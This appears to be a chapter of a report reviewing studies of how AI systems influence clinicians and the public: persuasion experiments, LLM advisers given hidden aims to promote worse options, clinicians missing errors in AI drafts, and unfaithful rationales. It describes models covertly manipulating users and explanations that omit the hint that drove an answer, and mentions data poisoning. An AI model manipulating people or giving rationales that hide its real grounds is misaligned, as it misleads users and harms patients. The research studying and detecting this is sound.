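In experiments on the public, AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations, according to *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its own research. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's team left open whether an AI's own words are more persuasive than a person's, and this finding partly answers that question.

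But conversation does not always persuade people better than fixed text, and health may be an exception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, while others read cards slanted towards one option. On investments and public policy, the conversations generally changed more people's beliefs than the cards did.

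In the health task, people chose between two invented food supplements. When the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, people were less likely than those who read the cards to strengthen their preference for the promoted supplement. When the model was told to manipulate, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging. The cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, were also unusually persuasive. The task did not test clinicians, but it gives a reason not to attribute the result in neurocritical care to conversation alone.

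### Hidden aims in everyday advice

The closest parallel outside medicine is an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version in PNAS, September 2026). The 233 participants each took advice from GPT-4o on three hypothetical situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had one best option and three worse ones.

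Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One group's adviser was neutral, a second group's had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third group's had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the published paper by Azra Bihorac, reports that the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

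Most participants still called these advisers helpful. For purchases, 97.5% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one that also had tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 87.2%, 86.5% and 75.6%, in the same order. Bihorac asks what a health system learns from a survey showing that its clinicians are satisfied with a model. These results suggest that it learns little about whether the advice is good for patients.

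The influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. Some of Sabour and colleagues' participants mentioned ulterior motives without being asked about them. Among those making purchase decisions, 13.2% did so when the adviser had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also had influence tactics. Each group had about 40 people, so these percentages are imprecise.

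Both experiments found that people can follow harmful advice without recognising its purpose, but the experiments differ in ways that affect how strongly their results support each other.

| | Barrit and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 225 physicians working in their own field | 233 people whose tasks needed little expertise |
| Comparison | Each physician used both assistants | Each person had one of three advisers |
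| Comparison adviser | Instructed to promote correct options | Instructed to be neutral |
| Outcome | Diagnostic and treatment decisions | Ratings of options before and after the conversation |
| What a wrong choice would mean in real life | Possible death or disability | A bad purchase or a poor way of coping |
| Suspicion | Two physicians suspected systematic steering | Up to 28.9% of a group mentioned possible ulterior motives |

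Physicians may appear less suspicious than shoppers in the last row because the two situations differed. Shoppers expect someone to try to sell them things, and some of the worse products resembled common online scams. Physicians have less reason to expect that a clinical assistant has been set up to harm patients. They had also used the same model when it was giving good advice, which may have increased their trust in it.

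### Would this happen on a hospital ward?

The physicians' answers affected no real patients, and people may be harder to influence when a decision has consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person made no difference to how much they gave. But ChatGPT had no hidden aim in that study, and a donation depends mostly on a person's values, whereas the right treatment depends on facts that a doctor may get wrong.

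A hospital also has safeguards that the experiment left out. A pharmacist may question a dose, a colleague may disagree at the next ward round, and the patient's condition may contradict the diagnosis. One of the best safeguards is a patient who can correct a false statement, as the London man did, but many neurocritical care patients are unconscious. The 49% also applies only to decisions the assistant was targeting, so it is not an error rate for a whole day's work.

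Another limit is that the physicians had no warning that the assistant might steer them towards harmful choices. Doctors in ordinary practice do not expect this either. It is unclear whether a warning would have helped. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about social issues with a biased writing assistant. Their opinions moved towards its bias even when researchers had warned them beforehand.

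More specific warnings seem to work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek everyday advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw manipulative passages flagged during the conversation, with an explanation of whose interests the passages might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people without this help. A hospital would need software that could recognise manipulative passages in clinical advice, where a false statement about a drug may look like any other medical sentence.

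The experiment with physicians cannot show how often deployed assistants behave this way, because the researchers gave the assistant its harmful aim. Models differ in how readily they accept such instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked several models to persuade people of conspiracy theories. Most did so effectively, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Refusal protects against malicious instructions, but probably not against a harmful aim trained into the model through data poisoning.

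A model that tries to manipulate people more often doesn't necessarily succeed more. In the public policy conversations studied by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative language when it was instructed to use it, and 8.8% did when it was given only a hidden goal. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds. Even the 8.8% rate can't be applied to ordinary assistants, which should have no hidden goal.

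The expected harm depends heavily on how often an assistant has a harmful aim, and that frequency is missing. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 1,000 comparable decisions a day with an assistant, and the 47-point effect applies to them. If the assistant had a harmful aim in one decision out of 10,000, it would cause about one extra harmful decision every three weeks. If someone corrupted the assistant for all users, it would cause about 470 a day until somebody noticed.

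Like the drug company behind Practice Fusion's paid alerts, a commercial sponsor would want doctors to choose its product from a list of options that all look reasonable. It would rarely want a decision that experts agree is harmful. An experiment outside medicine comes closer to this kind of choice between reasonable options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis to study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that method.

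The specialists chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A doctor influenced this way could give a sincere and medically sound written reason for every prescription.

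## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review AI-written text?

Clinicians also review text that AI has written for them to send or file, such as replies to patients, discharge summaries and consultation notes. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, they let through between 45% and 67% of the errors. Reviewing this text should be easier than judging a diagnosis, because the clinician has often just seen the patient and can compare the draft with the record.

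### Replies to patients

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI drafts for answering 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which were factual mistakes or harmful omissions, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts.

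Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. If that range describes the four drafts separately, seven to nine physicians sent each one unedited. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in.

Even so, 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe to use. Their judgment fits what they saw, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and most physicians missed the errors in most of the other four. A survey of reviewers reflects only the errors they noticed, so it tends to make a system look safer than it is.

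The experiment included only four errors, and the physicians had never met the patients. A doctor who knows that a patient stopped a drug last month might catch a mistake that a stranger would miss. But doctors answering messages between appointments may read less carefully than volunteers in a study.

### Discharge documents for children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that tested clinician review during real care in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents that were either assembled from standard templates or written with AI assistance. For the AI-assisted documents, an open-weight LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician then reviewed. The final analysis included 117 children, 58 of whom had AI-assisted documents.

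Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. For example, a doctor might write that a patient has a history of "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A model could expand this to "multiple sclerosis", and the sentence would still make sense.

Clinicians corrected unsupported additions more often than wrong expansions. The two kinds of error were equally common in the same set of drafts, so this difference probably reflects something about the errors themselves. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share corrected is about 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and 13% to 48% for wrong expansions.

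Review therefore changed the mix of errors as well as the number. Wrong expansions made up half of these 44 errors before review, and 16 of the 20 that remained in the record for the next doctor to read.

Nobody rated any discrepancy in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential, and families who received AI-assisted documents understood them about as well as other families understood theirs. These results are reassuring, especially since the patients were real. But finding no serious error in 58 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would mean five serious errors a day in a department that sends home 100 children a day. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and 36 of the 153 children were missing from the analysis.

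### False claims in research abstracts

Doctors also use LLMs to summarise research, where there is no patient record to check against. Yesil's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes a study published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. In the study, 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5 in its slower "Thinking" mode. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false ones with a plausible explanation.

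| Abstract | Doctor would act on it | Doctor would not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 31 | 9 |
| False | 23 | 17 |

The doctors would have acted on 78% of the true abstracts and 58% of the false ones. Each abstract had a 50% chance of being true, and 57% of those the doctors would have acted on were true. With only 80 ratings from 20 people, the seven-point gain from their judgement could be due to chance.

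Yesil attributes the result to polished writing, but the data only partly support this. Doctors gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar, so the false ones evidently looked sound. But whether a doctor would act on an abstract was related only to its scores for accuracy, precision and structure, not grammar. That relationship is hard to interpret, because a doctor who believes an abstract will naturally rate it as accurate and also want to act on it. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to present the same claims in polished and clumsy versions.

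The doctors were also answering a questionnaire, and in practice they might look for the full paper before changing a patient's treatment. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides checking an AI answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited source exists and contains the claim, that the model has interpreted the source properly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. Only the first step is quick. Doctors who do all three for every answer repeat much of the work that the model was meant to save them.

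### Which errors can a reviewer see?

An error that contradicts the record is the easiest to prove. If a discharge summary gives a patient's troponin as 4 and the laboratory reported 38, anyone who opens the results can see that the summary is wrong. Dates can be checked against the record in the same way. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 15 surgeons made 150 assessments of AI-written summaries and gave one of the two lowest scores for correctness 35 times. In 26 of those 35 assessments, they thought the model had got a postoperative date wrong. However, the surgeons had been asked to judge correctness, and a busy doctor may never open the results.

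Unsupported additions can be obvious to a clinician who saw the patient. Mrs Marsh's doctor may remember that nobody repeated her troponin, and so notice that "second troponin normal" is wrong. This could explain why clinicians in the paediatric trial removed 82% of such additions, while junior clinicians did far worse in another experiment, which was published in September 2026. Ashoo describes how the junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. They had no real patient to remember, and probably less medical knowledge than the clinicians in the paediatric trial.

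*For the record* (2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to find because there is nothing on the page to question. If the summary never mentions that Mrs Marsh still needs a second troponin test, the doctor has to think of the test without a prompt.

Errors in normal clinical language, such as the wrong expansions and false abstracts, are hard to catch for a different reason. The reviewer sees the words but has no reason to question them.

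| Kind of error | Example in Mrs Marsh's summary | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the record | "Troponin 4" when the result was 38 | Open the results and compare |
| Adds something | "Second troponin normal" when nobody repeated the test | Remember the case or search the record |
| Leaves something out | No mention of the test she still needs | Work out what ought to be there |
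| Reads like normal clinical language | "Multiple sclerosis" for "MS" | Doubt a sentence that seems fine |

These kinds of error overlap. A wrong expansion may also contradict the record, which makes it a visible error because a doctor could prove it wrong by checking the original notes. Clinicians still missed most of these errors, and whether they notice one depends on whether something prompts them to look.

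Reviewers can do very well when mistakes stand out. *For the record* also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition software often replaces a word with one that sounds similar but makes no sense in context, and the doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say. LLMs write sentences that make sense even when they are false, so reviewers may not catch LLM errors as well.

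### How often do AI-written summaries contain errors?

Published error rates differ widely because researchers count different things. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 AI-written notes of primary care consultations sentence by sentence, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted whole summaries instead, and reports hallucinations in 42% of 100 summaries by the 2023 model GPT-4.

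These figures are closer than they seem. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues had about 29 sentences each. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes will contain at least one. Buyers would probably form very different opinions of the same product depending on which of these two percentages they heard.

Omissions, which give a reviewer less to look at, were more common than hallucinations. The doctors found 1,712 omissions in the 450 notes, or nearly four per note, compared with 191 hallucinations. A smaller share of the omissions were major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

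| Text | Model | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 consultation notes (2025) | An LLM in 18 different set-ups | 0.42 per note | 3.8 per note |
| 100 emergency summaries (2025) | GPT-4 | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| 58 paediatric discharge drafts (2026) | An open-weight LLM | 0.38 unsupported additions per draft | Not in the published summary of the trial |

The newer rate in the last row is very similar to the rate in the first, although the documents and counting methods differed. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a comparison of two AI scribes in routine use in outpatient clinics. Both continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

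A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and the much older GPT-3.5, in which the rate of support from evidence was between 60% and 65% for all three. The assessments drew on outside evidence, which is harder than summarising one consultation.

The instructions given to a model can matter more than how new it is. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 set-ups on the same 25 consultations. One detailed prompt led to four major hallucinations in 25 notes. When the researchers had the model first list the facts and then write the note from that list, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. This set-up produced almost a third of all the major hallucinations in the study. A supplier could make a similar change overnight, and the software would look the same to the doctors who sign the notes.

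Errors also tend to occur where they can do harm. Hallucinations in the emergency summaries and major hallucinations in the consultation notes were both most common in the plan, the section that lists treatment and follow-up. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), clinicians rated the plan as complete in 79% of their assessments during development, compared with 91% to 95% for the clinical summary. However, the potential harm was usually low. Errors in the emergency summaries averaged 0.57 on a seven-point harm scale, and only three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

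The fair comparison for AI-written text is what clinicians write themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians' notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which automated drafts posed fewer safety risks than summaries written by rushed doctors.

AI-written and physician-written texts may also contain different kinds of errors. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, published in November 2026, compares 70 pairs of consent texts for targeted therapies. Hallucinations appeared in 27.1% of the AI texts and none of the physicians' texts. Omissions appeared in 8.6% of the AI texts and 20% of the physicians', though that difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds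 for summaries, a hospital that adopts AI drafts will have fewer omissions in its records but more false statements, which its staff have had little practice in looking for.

### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Hospitals can easily record whether a clinician changed a draft, and researchers often record it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists message length and edit distance among the common measures for AI-drafted replies. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

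The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes one character and might save a life, while replacing "Dear Mrs Marsh" with "Hi Ellen" changes many more characters and makes no medical difference.

In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts, but 20 of the 44 known errors stayed in. Clinicians made 24 corrections of the two kinds that the researchers counted, in at most 24 documents. At least half of the 48 edited documents must therefore have been edited for some other reason, such as style or a different kind of mistake.

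Changes in editing rates over time are just as ambiguous. If doctors edit 80% of drafts in January and 40% in June, the model may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading closely. Heavy editing also has several possible explanations. In pilots covered by the scoping review, clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, and the drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. According to a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research centre, a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts could add to clinicians' editing work. Much of that work may have been to make the replies shorter or more personal.

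To measure how safe the reviewed text is, someone other than the reviewer has to list the errors in the original draft, check which remain in the saved version, and judge how much harm each could do. Software that compares the two versions shows only what changed, so it can't identify the errors the reviewer missed. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports only moderate agreement among experts on the type of a hallucination and its clinical risk, so a hospital would need more than one assessor.

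Careful review is slow. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that comes to an hour and a half of editing a day. If a hospital expects AI drafts to save time, its doctors have a reason to rush their review.

### Do reviewers miss more errors as errors become rarer?

There is good reason to suspect that clinicians miss a larger share of errors in AI-written text when errors are rare. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and the same happens when radiologists look for cancers on mammograms. The mammogram findings are direct evidence from medicine, but they concern finding disease in an image, and the effect may differ for false sentences in a fluent letter.

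Comparing the studies of AI-written text doesn't settle whether clinicians catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts contained errors, and physicians caught a third of them. In the study of abstracts, half contained false claims, and doctors rejected 43% of those. The difference looks like an effect of prevalence, but the tasks, doctors and errors also differed. In the paediatric trial, clinicians corrected 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another, although both were equally common, so the kind of error can make a large difference on its own.

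A proper test would show similar clinicians the same errors at different frequencies, for example in one draft out of five and one out of 100. At the lower frequency, researchers would need 5,000 reviews to get 50 chances to catch an error, which would take 375 hours of clinicians' time at 4.5 minutes per review.

A drop in reviewers' vigilance matters less if they were catching few errors to begin with. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch a third of them, as in Biro's experiment. Errors then remain in about 13% of the final texts. If a better model reduces the error rate in drafts to 10%, fewer final texts will contain errors even if reviewers stop catching any.

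The danger is greater for errors that people now catch well. If 20% of drafts contain an unsupported addition and clinicians remove 82% of these, as in the paediatric trial, 3.6% of the final texts are wrong. A better model could halve the additions, but the records could still get worse if clinicians responded by checking less carefully. If they stopped checking altogether, 10% of the final texts would be wrong, almost three times as many as before.

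## Do explanations help clinicians see that the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often miss a false statement that reads like normal clinical language, because nothing prompts them to doubt it. An explanation might give them a reason to check. Suppose the software rates a patient "Low risk" and gives "troponin normal" as the reason. Her doctor remembers a raised result, opens the laboratory page, finds a troponin of 38 and realises that the software never received it. If the screen had shown only "Low risk", the doctor might have sent her home.

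The main argument for explanations in clinical decision support is that a clinician who sees the grounds for a recommendation can reject it when those grounds are bad. Regulators have accepted this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar duty in the European Union's AI Act.

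Even a perfect explanation would not reveal some faults. If the nurse had swapped Mrs Marsh's blood tube, the explanation would give a troponin of 4 as the reason, and her record would show the same value. If a payer had raised the "low risk" cut-off, a list of her test results would not show who chose it. An explanation can help only when it shows the fault and the clinician recognises it as one.

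### Kinds of explanation

Explanations can be local, covering one prediction about one patient, or global, covering how the system works in general. Heat maps and most written rationales are local.

| Kind | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most influenced the model | Whether those parts matter for the disease |
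| Marked features (local) | A box around a shadow on this patient's X-ray | Whether the shadow is there and looks abnormal |
| Typical example (global) | A textbook image of the disease that the system compares with new cases | Whether the patient's image resembles it |
| Written rationale | Sentences that give reasons for the answer | The facts in them, and whether the conclusion follows |

A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which feature in that area. If the colours cover the lower left lung, a radiologist can't tell whether the model was responding to fluid, an old scar or a flaw in the image. A written rationale is easier to check because it names the finding.

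### Why a written rationale may not be the real reason

An LLM generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they can be plausible without being the real reasons behind its answer. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Many current models write out steps before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text lets the model do more computation and can improve its accuracy, but may not represent the process that determined the answer. Users often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model.

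The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the AI's answer themselves, so they know what caused the change. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. They then added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude left it out about half the time. A doctor reading those explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

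Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out one step of the stated reasoning at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This result is weaker evidence, because a well-supported answer can still hold without one of its reasons. A doctor who suspects a heart attack from the symptoms, the heart tracing and the troponin would still suspect it without the tracing. Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals. The researchers conclude that removals helped more often than they hurt, but they calculated the two rates on different sets of questions.

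Other tests had similar results. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes edits to important clinical content, such as the severity of a condition or whether a finding was present. In about 73% of the edits meant to break the reasoning, the rationale did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful rationales than incorrect ones, perhaps because the models recalled familiar answers and then attached reasons to them. Whatever the cause, an unfaithful rationale is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer, so *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats faithfulness as separate from correctness and completeness.

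An unfaithful rationale can still help a doctor catch an error. If "troponin normal" is false, Mrs Marsh's doctor learns that something is wrong, even if that claim had no influence on the model's answer. But even if every reason on the screen is sound, the doctor can't conclude that the model used those reasons, or that no hint or hidden instruction affected its answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers. They worry that text resembling human reasoning makes the model seem authoritative, which leads people to defer to it. Experiments on clinicians can test whether that happens.

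### Heat maps that pointed at the bones

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations under favourable conditions by deliberately building models that relied on bad grounds and then displaying those grounds. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of breathing, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

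Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. A randomly chosen 226 of the 457 clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan account. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so clinicians who understood the map had good reason to distrust the prediction.

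Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the loss from biased predictions by about 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have made the loss slightly worse or offset up to about two thirds of it, but they are very unlikely to have offset all of it. The paper's conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is a little firmer than that interval allows, but hospitals can't rely on a safeguard that might do nothing.

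The break-even formula used for the radiographers, *g*/(*g* + *h*), can be applied here too. With predictions alone, the gain was 2.9 and the loss was 11.3, so the AI does more harm than good if more than about 20% of its predictions are biased in this way. With heat maps, the limit is about 33%. Most of that improvement could be due to chance, since neither the gain nor the loss differed much between the two conditions.

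Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which may be why highlighting the bones did not make the bias clear to them. A coloured patch on a collarbone might mean that the model is estimating age, but it might also look like an imprecise map of the lung beside it. Clinicians who saw the problem still had to make a diagnosis. The patient could have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason, and a high figure on the screen may still influence a clinician who distrusts it.

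*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) summarises a study of brain scans in which heat maps also added little. The 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The 0.8-point gain from heat maps could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

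### When explanations persuade

A 2022 experiment compared two other kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a local explanation, with boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a global explanation, which set the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

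When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, and those who saw the typical example were right 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Only the difference for correct advice was statistically significant, but each physician saw just two X-rays with wrong advice, which may have been too few to detect a difference. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful.

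All the advice in that experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Physicians were still wrong on about three quarters of the misleading cases, even though they had an explanation to inspect and had all opened the X-ray before the advice appeared.

The skin-diagnosis study described earlier did include people who saw no explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first reported it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In one part, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. The last column of the table applies the same break-even formula to the results.

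| What people saw | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 8.6 points | 14.6 points | 37% |
| With a heat map | 9.5 points | 15.3 points | 38% |
| With similar images | 10.9 points | 17.0 points | 39% |
| With a written rationale | 13.4 points | 21.1 points | 39% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more without making them noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so the break-even share, at which the gains and losses cancel out, barely changed. People still benefited on average because the AI was wrong about only one photograph in six.

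GPT-4V wrote the rationales to explain predictions made by a different model, so they could not have recorded how those predictions arose. They rarely contained invented features. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's uneven halves. Anyone could see that the halves were uneven, and this is a recognised warning sign. The AI gave the sign too much weight, but it takes training to recognise that. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that members of the public found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

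Medical students know more than the public but showed a similar pattern. Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 written cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then revised their answer. Explanations raised the probability students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

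Explanations did the most harm to students who were right at first and then got wrong advice from the AI. These students ended with an average of 35.7% on the correct drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one. But explanations helped students who were wrong at first when the AI was right, raising their final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Because GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses, and explanations raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

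Khanna and colleagues describe the effect with a model of how people should revise a belief. Let *p* be the probability that a student first gives to the drug the AI recommends, *μ* the AI's accuracy and *ψ* the extra weight that an explanation adds. With five options, the student's new odds on that drug are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *μ*/((1 − *μ*)/4) × *ψ*

Suppose a student thinks the drug the AI recommends has only a 5% chance of being correct. If the AI is 73% accurate and the student gives its advice no extra weight (*ψ* = 1), the student should raise that estimate to about 36% and will probably keep the original choice. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight (*ψ* = 2), the estimate rises to 53% and the student switches.

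Explanations would help people detect errors if *ψ* were usually higher for right advice than for wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues assume that *ψ* is the same on average for both, because an LLM writes equally fluent reasons for either. Their results roughly fit this assumption. They calculated from the students' revisions how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Explanations raised that figure from 84% to 88% when the advice was right and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. The students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but explanations hardly improved this ability.

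*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) describes a trial with less experienced students. Da Teng and colleagues gave 25 exam questions to 111 students who had not yet started their main clinical training. Students without explanations got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23% and those with misleading ones 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. In the misleading group, 70% of the errors, or about 64% of all answers, were the wrong answer that the explanation promoted.

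It is unclear why the students followed misleading explanations so often but gained almost nothing from correct ones. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less directly to an answer. The comparison group also seems to have received no AI advice, so the trial can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of its explanation. Khanna's experiment can, because students in every group saw the AI's recommendation.

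### Do experienced doctors resist?

The other part of the skin study tested 153 primary care physicians, who typed in their own diagnoses for 12 photographs. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

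That may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so few of their diagnoses could change from right to wrong. The comparison with the public is also unfair, because the public only had to choose between two options.

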